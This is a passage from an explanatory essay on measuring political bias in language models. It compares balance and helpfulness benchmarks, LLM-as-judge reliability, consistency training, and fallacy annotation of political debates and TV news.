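| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

*Scores from GPT-5.5 as judge. Higher is better.*

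None of the untrained models reached 50% for balanced rhetoric, but a model can score below 50% even when the bias in most of its pairs is slight. For example, if a pair with slight bias earns half a point and one with frequent bias earns nothing, GPT-5.5 would score 38% with slight bias in 76% of pairs and frequent bias in the rest.

The score also leaves out which side the model favoured, although the judge records this for each biased pair. A model that favoured the left in half of the pairs and the right in the other half would score as badly as one that always favoured the left. Gubelmann and Karray's bias score has the opposite weakness, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

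Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of all answers, so despite its name, it doesn't measure consistency. A model would score 75% if it fully helped one side and partially helped the other, or if it gave each side full help half of the time and partial help the other half. GPT-5.5's 76.3% therefore doesn't show whether it helped both sides equally.

The help score is still useful because a model can look balanced by saying very little. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 48.6% for balanced rhetoric, the highest of the untrained models in the table, but only 24.4% for help. Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the political even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. Balance rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but help fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

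### When the two sides are not twins

A low balance score shows that a model treats paired topics differently, but the difference is sometimes justified. In one pair, the tasks are to argue that systemic racism is good and that rugged individualism is good. A model that argues only for rugged individualism has made a reasonable distinction, but the judge could still mark the pair as biased.

Most pairs are better matched than this one, but few match exactly. Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair account of each might contain different amounts of criticism. As with flag rates for two parties' speeches, part of the gap may come from what the model is describing. The Haley and Harris arguments had less of this problem because the formal versions differed only in names and parties.

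The score also combines all 38 techniques. A model could lose points because it used warmer adjectives for one side, even if it questioned both sides' evidence equally. A separate score for asymmetric skepticism would be more informative about fallacy labels.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. Their method, Political Consistency Training, has four main steps:

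1. They took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and a language model selected roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics.
2. For the helpfulness half of the training, a language model wrote 500 requests of the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a position, policy, movement or figure from one side.
3. For the balance half, they used 500 neutral requests of the form "Tell me about X". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers to each, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant.
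4. Qwen3-14B answered the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In the balance half, the judge placed each answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left reference) to 5 (as right-wing as the right reference). An answer in the middle earned 4 points, one slightly to either side earned 2, and one at either end earned 1. The judge also rated the answer's substance, which was worth 0, 1 or 3 points. The reward was the product:

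reward = points for balance × points for substance

A balanced answer with a real conclusion therefore earned 12 points (4 × 3). A balanced answer that avoided any conclusion earned 4, and a strongly slanted one with a conclusion earned 3. An answer with no substance earned nothing, however balanced it was. Adding the points instead would have let the model earn 4 for balance with an empty answer.

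Training raised Qwen3-14B's balance score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its help score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any of the commercial models' scores. GPT-5.5 judged the final test, so the improvement didn't come just from learning what Gemini rates highly. "Tell me how good X is" appeared in both the training and test requests, but the balance score also rose from 20.2% to 60.5% on "Argue that...", which wasn't used in training.

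These large gains from only 1,000 requests show that a model's slant can be changed, but not that the trained model is neutral. "Balanced" here means halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit any asymmetry between them. Also, if one side's case on some issue rests mostly on bad arguments, an accurate answer would be closer to the other side's answer than the halfway point is.

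Phan and colleagues didn't test whether the training changed how Qwen3-14B judges arguments. A party-swap test on the model before and after training would be easy to run and would show whether balanced writing and evenhanded labelling go together.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test called Paired Prompts, in which a model receives requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

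- Even-handedness is whether both requests get helpful answers with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is how often an answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- Refusals is how often the model declines to help.

In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

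OpenAI's test grades single answers instead of pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One question about the US border asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", while another says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades each answer on five axes:

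- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

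OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political arguments.

The tests reward different behaviour. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude to end a persuasive text with opposing perspectives, which raises its score on one of Anthropic's measures. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge, however, lowers the score if the opposing material interferes with what the user wanted. Their training also gives the highest reward to answers that reach a verdict on a political topic, but OpenAI's grader might penalise such a verdict as a personal opinion.

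### How one model can score 90% and 38%

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's even-handedness test on newer models too. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on that test but only 38.0% for balanced rhetoric on their own test.

One reason is that the two tests measure different things. If GPT-5.5 wrote two essays with equally strong evidence and equal detail, they would pass as even-handed help. But the judge of balanced rhetoric could still find a slight bias if one essay said that Democrats "noted" a problem and the other said that Republicans "claimed" one.

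The requests also differ, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for balanced rhetoric on requests worded "Argue that..." but 18.0% on those worded "Tell me how...". The first wording makes clear that the user wants one side's case. The second sounds more like a factual question, so models may be more likely to correct the claims in some requests.

The tests' rankings of the models differ less than their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Apart from the tie, the order is the same for balanced rhetoric. Much of the gap between 90% and 38% therefore seems to come from differences in how strict the scoring is. Strictness doesn't explain all of it, though, because untrained Qwen3-14B matched DeepSeek at 82% for even-handedness but scored 12 points lower than DeepSeek for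 balanced rhetoric.

A company reporting 95% and a critic reporting 38% could therefore both be describing the same behaviour accurately. The stricter test is more relevant to fallacy labels because it measures uneven scrutiny, but it also counts many differences unrelated to reasoning.

### An American test and a Swedish one

Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. The Washington Post asked chatbots about controversial political matters and checked whether the answers were balanced. As Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, recounts, ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that were exclusively left-leaning:

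| Model | Exclusively left-leaning answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the social network Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Claude presented both sides in the other 57% of its answers and Gemini in the other 93%. All of these percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If the test had 30, each answer counted for more than three percentage points, and Claude and Grok differed by only one answer.

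*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of six models, run before Sweden's parliamentary election. The researchers combined 107 political proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a press release. They wrote each request in neutral, positive and negative versions, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, with a separate category for refusals.

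To compare the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, Bruinsma and colleagues used only the neutral requests to give each model an average position on each proposal, from −2 (against) to +2 (for). They took the parties' positions, on the same scale, from online voter guides. A model's distance from a party is the average gap between their positions on the 97 proposals for which every party had a position.

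All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But the other parties weren't much further away, and no model's distances to any two parties differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that no model clearly prefers a party.

Grok 4.3 differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It tended to oppose a third legal gender (−0.46), while the others supported it on average (+0.83). In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researcher Moa Johansson links Grok's answers to Elon Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his views. In the Washington Post's test, Grok also took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights.

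The difference in country probably explains part of the contrast between the two tests. Support for tax-funded healthcare is a left-wing position in the United States, but the Swedish parties hardly differ on it, so the same text could count as left-leaning in one country and centrist in the other. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similarly designed American study in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

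The task also matters. The Post's questions let a model choose which side to present, whereas the Swedish requests named a proposal and asked for a text about it. Even the neutral version of a request could invite support, as in the paper's example, which asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

The models seem to have gone along with whatever the request proposed. When the request was neutral, none of them wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, which included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are opposite positions in Swedish politics. A model that supports every proposal will agree with each party some of the time, which could hide a political leaning.

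The distance measure can also make a balanced model look closer to one party. A party's position is always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would be at least 1 point away from every party and closest to whichever party held the mildest views. On 77 of the 107 proposals, most of the texts from OpenAI's model were neutral, so its slightly smaller distance from the Social Democrats might reflect how strongly the parties hold their views rather than which views the model shares.

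The Swedish result is good evidence that these models don't consistently write in favour of one party when users ask for help with a text, but weaker evidence that they scrutinise both sides equally. When explicitly asked for a text against a proposal, the models complied at least 97% of the time on average, but these averages combine left-wing and right-wing proposals. Comparing the quality of the criticism of left-wing and right-wing proposals would come closer to testing whether the models reason evenhandedly.

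The Post's categories don't settle that question either, because an answer that presents both sides can still raise doubts about only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post but scored only 40.5% for balanced rhetoric on Phan and colleagues' test, though the tasks in the two tests also differed.

### Models grading models

Language models graded the answers in the Phan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Swedish tests. In the first three, the main grader was also one of the models under test or a version of one. A grader that shares the political leaning of the model it grades may fail to flag a slanted answer. It may also be worse at spotting unfair criticism of one side. This is a serious problem when the grader has to find straw men and personal attacks, because it could apply those fallacy labels unevenly itself.

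The usual reply is to repeat the grading with models from other companies. Phan and colleagues did this with three more judges:

| Model under test | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 37.9% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 33.1% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
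| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 56.6% | 59.8% | 45.2% |

*Scores for balanced rhetoric.*

Every judge ranked the trained Qwen3-14B first, so that finding doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. The judges didn't generally favour themselves. GPT-5.5 gave itself a higher score than Gemini did, but a lower one than Claude did. On the average of the two scores, Claude ranked itself last among the six commercial models it judged.

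When models were ranked by the average of the two scores, only the top and bottom places stayed the same across judges, although Phan and colleagues write that the ranking does not change. Qwen3-14B was first after training and last before it. Among the same six commercial models, GPT-5.5 came first when it was the judge and fourth when Gemini was. The gaps are small, so a claim that one commercial model is slightly more balanced than another needs support from more than one judge.

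Anthropic had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 regrade some of its answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other in 85% of cases in a similar exercise. Most pairs pass the test, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Anthropic also found a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' even-handedness scores for the models. But there were only six models, and one of them, Llama 4, scored far below the rest. The correlation could be high just because both graders scored Llama 4 the lowest.

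The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the graders on 250 prompts and finds the largest gap in their scores for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, for instance when it only said that the issue was complex. It also rated some pairs as even when both answers were useful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders had the same instructions, so they must have weighed parts of them differently. The pairs they disagreed about are the kind in which a model quietly makes a better case for one side.

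Agreement between graders doesn't rule out a shared political leaning. A shared leaning would probably inflate good scores more than it would create bad ones, because a grader with the same slant as a model would tend to overlook it. A score of 95% is therefore more open to this objection than a score of 38%. But a grader with a strong leaning could also mistake a balanced pair for one that favours the other side, so some low scores could be too low.

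Human graders could help if they came from both political sides and rated the same answers. Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 texts for two people to classify, but the work isn't finished. Researchers could also test the grading models. Phan and colleagues already have hundreds of answers that Gemini wrote with a deliberate left-wing or right-wing slant. A grading model that saw these answers without knowing their origin should detect both kinds of slant equally often. If it missed more of the left-wing slant, it shouldn't be used to judge whether other models are evenhanded.

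## Fallacy labels on real political speech

Researchers, crowd workers or language models wrote most of the arguments in the earlier experiments. Politicians' own words are harder to judge because they mix reasons with slogans, insults and half-finished thoughts. Base rates are also a problem again, because a model that flags one party's speeches more often could be biased, or that party's speeches could contain more fallacies.

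### Presidential debates

*Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates* (Goffredo et al., 2022) labels 1,628 fallacious arguments in 31 debates from US presidential campaigns. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues) presents a web application for the 44 televised debates from 1960 to 2020. The application detects fallacies and rewrites them into a "clearer and fairer version", so if it wrongly flags an argument, it could also change what the politician appears to have argued.

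*Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested systems on two newer debates, Donald Trump against Joe Biden in June 2024 and against Kamala Harris that September. Teams could train their systems on the older debates. Two specialists in argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments, labelled the new debates using Goffredo et al.'s guidelines. The test set has 229 sentences with a fallacy and 1,946 without.

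| Fallacy | Example from an older debate | Sentences in the 2024 debates | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | "the same kind of woolly thinking" | 142 | 0.41 |
| Ad hominem | "Governor Carter apparently doesn't know the facts." | 46 | 0.36 |
| Appeal to authority | Quoting George Will on freedom in Russia | 16 | 0.34 |
| False cause | Saying that investment won the Cold War | 16 | 0.22 |
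| Slogan | "We have to practice what we preach." | 9 | 0.71 |
| Slippery slope | Warning that a problem will cost trillions without action today | 0 | none |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two specialists' kappa was 0.48 on whether a sentence contained any fallacy. If each flagged about a tenth of the sentences, each would have flagged only about half of the sentences the other did.

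The examples show why annotators might disagree. Saying that Carter doesn't know the facts is fair criticism if he had just misstated them, so an annotator would have to check what he said before calling this a fallacy. Several of the other examples are barely arguments. Appeals to emotion make up 62% of the fallacies in the 2024 debates, so a difference between the parties on this test would mostly reflect how emotionally the candidates spoke, not how well their reasons supported their conclusions.

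The systems did badly at detection. Mancini and colleagues' baseline, a small language model called RoBERTa, had the best score on text, an F1 of 0.277. The two competing teams scored 0.253 and 0.220. A program that flagged every sentence would score 0.19, since it would find all 229 fallacies but be right only about a tenth of the time. The overview's abstract gives a best score of 0.34, which isn't in its results table but matches one team's score on a portion of the older debates that the team had set aside to check its system.

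*Argumentative Fallacy Detection in Political Debates* (Cantín Larumbe and Chust Vendrell, 2025) also reported an accuracy of 90.3% on the older debates. A program that never flagged anything would have been slightly more accurate, because about 90.8% of the sentences in the data contained no fallacy. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 that was not trained on the debates reached an F1 of only 0.157. Systems were better at naming fallacies than at finding them, and the best one achieved a macro-F1 of 0.486 on sentences already identified as fallacious.

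These models were small or old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current chatbots would do. The test could still be useful for comparing parties. Mancini and colleagues report results by team and type of input (text, audio or both), not by candidate, but the debate transcripts identify the speakers, so a researcher could calculate each side's error rates from the same labels.

Such a comparison would have some advantages over one based on separate speeches, because rival candidates usually answer the same questions on the same evening. But Trump is the only Republican in the 2024 test, so a gap between the sides might reflect his way of speaking more than his party. The test also contains few fallacies. If each side had about 115 and a model missed half, the two miss rates would have to differ by roughly 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The older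 debates would be the better place to start because they have more speakers and more fallacies.

### Partisan rhetoric in television news

A much larger study, *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to compare the two sides' real speech. It analysed 408,464 episodes broadcast by six American stations between January 2013 and March 2025. The researchers divided the transcripts into segments of about 800 words and had GPT-4o score a sample of 86,131 segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral.

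GPT-4o also checked for eight features. Six cover criticising, supporting or blaming Democrats or Republicans. The other two are inflammatory or derogatory language and a focus on factual reporting. Smaller neural networks trained to reproduce GPT-4o's answers then labelled all 3.5 million segments.

| | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a clear partisan slant | over 90% | about 55% | 30% |
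| Segments supporting the favoured party's views | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Segments criticising the other party's views | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Segments with inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Segments focused on factual reporting | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

*The favoured party is the Republicans for Fox News and the Democrats for MSNBC and CNN.*

Fox was more partisan than MSNBC and CNN. It spent more time supporting its own side than attacking the other, while MSNBC and CNN spent more time attacking. MSNBC and CNN also moved left when a Republican was president and became more moderate under a Democrat, while Fox moved further right after each election, whoever won.

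None of the eight features is a fallacy. A presenter can criticise a party for good reasons, and a calm, factual segment can contain a hasty generalization. Inflammatory language comes closest, since it overlaps with personal attacks and appeals to emotion. If fallacy detectors react to inflammatory language, they would probably flag Fox more often than MSNBC. Those flags could be correct if presenters use inflammatory language instead of reasons, but not if they use it alongside reasons.

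### When several models agree

GPT-4o may lean left, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis of 10,000 episodes with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. They chose these models partly because earlier research had reported different political leanings in them. Grok's scores were more extreme at both ends, Gemini's and DeepSeek's were closer to the middle, and Llama's were slightly more towards the liberal end. But the main findings held with every model, including that Fox was more partisan.

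This is more reassuring if the models make their mistakes independently. If five judges each have a 20% chance of getting a comparison wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03% (0.2 to the fifth power). But if all five learned the same mistake from similar training text, that chance is still 20%, and using five judges is no more reliable than using one.

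A fairly small lean shared by the models could affect one of the main findings, that Fox was more partisan than MSNBC. From 2017 to 2020, Fox's average score was 74.9 and MSNBC's was 34.3, so Fox was 24.9 points from the neutral score of 50 and MSNBC was 15.7. If every model scored everything 4.6 points too conservative, both stations would really be 20.3 points from neutral and equally partisan. A left-leaning model might make this mistake by treating mildly liberal coverage as neutral.

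The three broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, had median scores between 49.5 and 50. The models rated these networks as neutral, but many conservatives dispute that rating, so the scores don't confirm that the scale's midpoint is right. Changes over time are more reliable, because a constant error would affect earlier and later scores equally. MSNBC's average, for example, fell by 11.8 points after the 2016 election.

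Grok is the most useful check because researchers have described it as conservative, yet it still rated Fox as more partisan. But a different Grok model often gave only the left-leaning side in the Washington Post's test, so Grok may not be far enough to the right to rule out a shared left lean. A better check would use a judge shown to make the opposite mistake, such as a model trained to treat mildly conservative coverage as neutral.

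Dutta and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people. Three trained research assistants scored 250 segments, and their average scores correlated strongly with the model's (0.92). However, a constant five-point gap between the two sets of scores would not lower the correlation. Dutta and colleagues also acknowledge that their assistants might share GPT's liberal bias, in which case even a perfect match wouldn't reveal it.

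The results for the separate features are less even, with GPT-4o more likely to miss rhetoric that favoured Democrats. Of the segments that most of the assistants had marked as criticising Republican views, it missed 39%, compared with 25% for criticism of Democratic views. It also missed 38% of the segments that supported Democratic views and 21% of those that supported Republican ones. The gap was smaller for blame, where it missed 24% of the segments that blamed Republicans and 18% of those that blamed Democrats.

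One would expect this pattern from a left-leaning judge, but the segments favouring Democrats may just have been subtler, and chance could explain part of the gap in such a small sample. If the same errors occurred throughout the collection, they could account for most or all of the nine-point difference between Fox and MSNBC in criticism of the other party, but not for the 30-point difference in support for their own party. The asymmetry between the stations is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. An audit of fallacy labels would need to check for different miss rates on the two sides.

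### Who writes the answer key

Any audit of error rates needs people to decide which arguments are fallacious. In *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025) tried to make these decisions less subjective by giving annotators a set of tests for each of 25 fallacies. To label a slippery slope, for example, annotators had to identify a starting event and a resulting event, then confirm that the text presents both as intentional, the second as a more extreme version of the first, and the first as an indirect cause of the second. The sentence "If we allow pet cats, someone will soon have a pet alligator" meets all three conditions.

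Three annotators trained in linguistics independently labelled three documents, about Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and a train derailment in Ohio. Agreement between pairs of annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 on whether a clause contained a fallacy. Agreement on which fallacy it contained was lower, from 0.47 to 0.72, excluding clauses that both annotators considered free of fallacies. A combined measure of agreement on both decisions ranged from 0.69 to 0.86.

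This is much better than the agreement on the presidential debates, but the annotators had trained together and the sample was small. The final answer key for the three documents contained only 14 fallacies. OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, labelled three of the 14 correctly, and GPT-4o labelled one correctly.

The agreement also depended on narrowing the set of fallacies. Blodgett and colleagues found that annotators with different knowledge or preconceptions reached different verdicts, so they concentrated on fallacies that a reader can identify from the text. They dropped the ordinary straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position to make it easier to attack, because an annotator would need to know what the opponent thinks. They kept a narrower version that requires little outside knowledge.

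Yet whether an argument is fallacious often depends on knowledge from outside the text. The politician in the earlier planning-rule example might know of five towns where her prediction came true. If she doesn't mention them, her warning could meet all three tests for a slippery slope, and annotators who follow the tests would agree that a reasonable prediction is fallacious. Clear tests can make labels consistent and limit the influence of politics, but they can also produce an answer key that marks too many arguments as fallacies because their form looks suspicious.

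### Do annotators excuse their own side?

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, tested whether ideology affects how people recognise straw men. They wrote 30 short exchanges in which a right-wing reply followed a left-wing argument, or the reverse. In 20 of them, the reply distorted the argument. For example, one speaker says that the country should do more for refugees fleeing war, and the other replies that it can't let "anyone and everyone" in without background checks.

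The 20 participants, all left-leaning, rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 10 and then explained their ratings in an interview. They were told to ignore their own views, but they rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones on average. A straw man, which misrepresents the opponent's position, lowered a reply's rating by only 0.85 points, so a reply's political side affected its rating about four times as much.

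Participants mentioned the distortion in fewer than half of the exchanges that contained a straw man, and the rate did not differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing straw men. This suggests that annotators may be less partisan when they look for a specific fault than when they rate an argument's overall quality.

But the experiment was too small to establish that. Within its margin of error, the odds of noticing a straw man on one side could be anywhere from a fifth to almost double the odds on the other. The interviewer also never asked directly about distortions, so some participants may have noticed one without mentioning it. Part of the gap in ratings could reflect the arguments themselves, since the left-wing and right-wing replies weren't matched. One right-wing reply accuses an opponent of using "the gender card to justify murder", which a conservative might also rate poorly.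 The experiment had no conservative participants, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from ideology.

If annotators do excuse their own side, the resulting bias can be hard to detect. Suppose each side makes 1,000 arguments, 200 of them fallacious. The annotators all favour side B and overlook 80 of its fallacies. Two models label the same arguments. One is as lenient towards side B as the annotators, and the other flags every fallacy and nothing else.

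| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that really are fallacious | 200 | 200 |
| Fallacies according to the annotators | 200 | 120 |
| Flags from the lenient model | 200 | 120 |
| Flags from the accurate model | 200 | 200 |
| Accurate model's "false positives" according to the annotators | 0 | 80 |

The lenient model gets a perfect score. The accurate model seems to have a false-positive rate of 9% on side B (80 of 880) and 0% on side A, so an auditor would conclude that it is biased against B. A developer who trained the accurate model on these labels would make it as biased as the lenient one.

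Annotators who excuse the same fallacies will agree with one another, so high agreement doesn't rule out political bias in the labels. A politically mixed group would probably have a lower kappa, but its disagreements would be informative. A researcher could calculate each model's error rates twice, using labels from left-leaning annotators and then from right-leaning ones. If a model looks harsher on the right with both sets of labels, its critics have a strong case. If the result depends on which set is used, it mainly reflects the annotators' judgments.

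Mancini and colleagues describe the expertise and English proficiency of the two people who labelled the 2024 debates, but not their politics. Removing the speakers' names would reduce any political bias in the labels a little, but almost anyone interested in politics would still recognise Trump's sentences.

### When unequal flags might be correct

Some people would object that a model can be evenhanded and still flag more fallacies on one side, because that side may argue worse, at least on some issues or in some periods.

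Hagendorff (2025) argues more broadly, in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, that training models to be harmless and honest necessarily makes them left-leaning. He reasons that liberals emphasise avoiding harm and treating people fairly, while developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty means following the best available evidence, and people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccines are more often on the far right. He concludes that researchers who treat this lean as a defect are in effect arguing against making models harmless and honest.

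As evidence, Hagendorff cites a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be more truthful on factual questions increased their left-leaning bias. He suggests this is because accepting the scientific consensus on topics such as climate and public health matches the liberal position.

The argument about honesty is stronger than the one about harm. If one party denies a well-established fact more often than the other, an honest model will contradict that party more often. Harm is less clear-cut because the two sides disagree about what is harmful. An opponent of abortion thinks it does grave harm, so a model trained to avoid harm could lean either way on abortion, depending on whose account of harm its developers accept. Hagendorff also notes that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise community and authority. The lean would then depend on which values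 developers choose.

None of this justifies giving different verdicts on matched arguments. Suppose one senator says a carbon tax would reduce emissions because her plumber says so, and another says it wouldn't because his plumber says so. Economics gives the first conclusion much more support, but neither plumber's opinion adds any. Flagging only the second argument would be belief bias. A model should flag both, though it could add that the first senator is right about the tax.

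Training a model to be truthful could even encourage this mistake. If developers mostly reward a model for endorsing true statements, it might learn to approve of any argument with a true conclusion. It would then overlook flaws in arguments for well-supported conclusions, which would benefit whichever side the evidence supported. Nobody seems to have tested whether truthfulness training has this effect on fallacy labels.

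Comparing a model's error rates on each side's speech can help show whether the model is biased or one side argues worse, provided that annotators from both parties supply the labels it is scored against. Both could be true at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

### Unfamiliar political language

A model might also treat parties differently because it has learned some kinds of political language better than others. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted texts from different parties. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other five were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

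A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability P(t) of a whole text t. For a text of L tokens, perplexity is

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict.

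In one test, Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how well the models predicted their election manifestos, using a related measure that adjusts for the number of characters. Scores ran from 0 for the hardest family to predict to 4 for the easiest, so a family with no overall advantage would average 2. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the model, while social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3.

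Conservative parties scored 2.4 to 3.1, better than liberal parties or those to the left of the social democrats, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the left. Perplexity on European Parliament debates also didn't change steadily from left to right. For the largest base model, Llama-3.1-70B, it was 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group. It was higher for the radical left (19.7), the liberals (20.6) and the Greens (21.0), and highest for members without a group (21.7), whom Lerner and Yvon place on the far right. But Europe of Freedom and Democracy, another group near the right end of their scale, had a perplexity of 17.9, about the same as the two main groups.

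Further training hardly changed the order. Across parties, the perplexities of a base model and its instruction-trained version had a correlation of at least 0.97. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences come from initial training, whereas Hagendorff attributes political bias to later training. Both claims can be true, because a model could learn to predict some parties' language better during initial training and acquire most of its political opinions later.

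Perplexity might affect fallacy labels if models interpret unfamiliar arguments less charitably, for instance by failing to fill in an unstated premise or mistaking an unusual phrase for an insult. There is some evidence of an effect in translation, where models tended to do worse on speeches from groups whose language they found harder to predict. But a text can be improbable because of its style, its subject or the names in it, so a low probability doesn't mean that the model would rate the content negatively.

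No one has shown that perplexity makes a model more likely to call an argument fallacious. A researcher could test this by rewriting a nationalist party's sound arguments in more familiar language, without changing the reasons, and checking whether the model labels fewer of them fallacious. The same test on Green and radical-left arguments would show whether the effect depends on unfamiliar wording or on the party's position.

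## Models as neutral reasoning aids

Most people who see a sentence highlighted and labeled "ad hominem" won't know how often such labels are wrong, but will still have to decide how seriously to take the label. Researchers have built tools that show readers these labels, rewrite the arguments, or teach people to find the faults themselves. The published evaluations of the first two systems described here don't compare how the systems treat the two parties.

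### A tool that flags and rewrites

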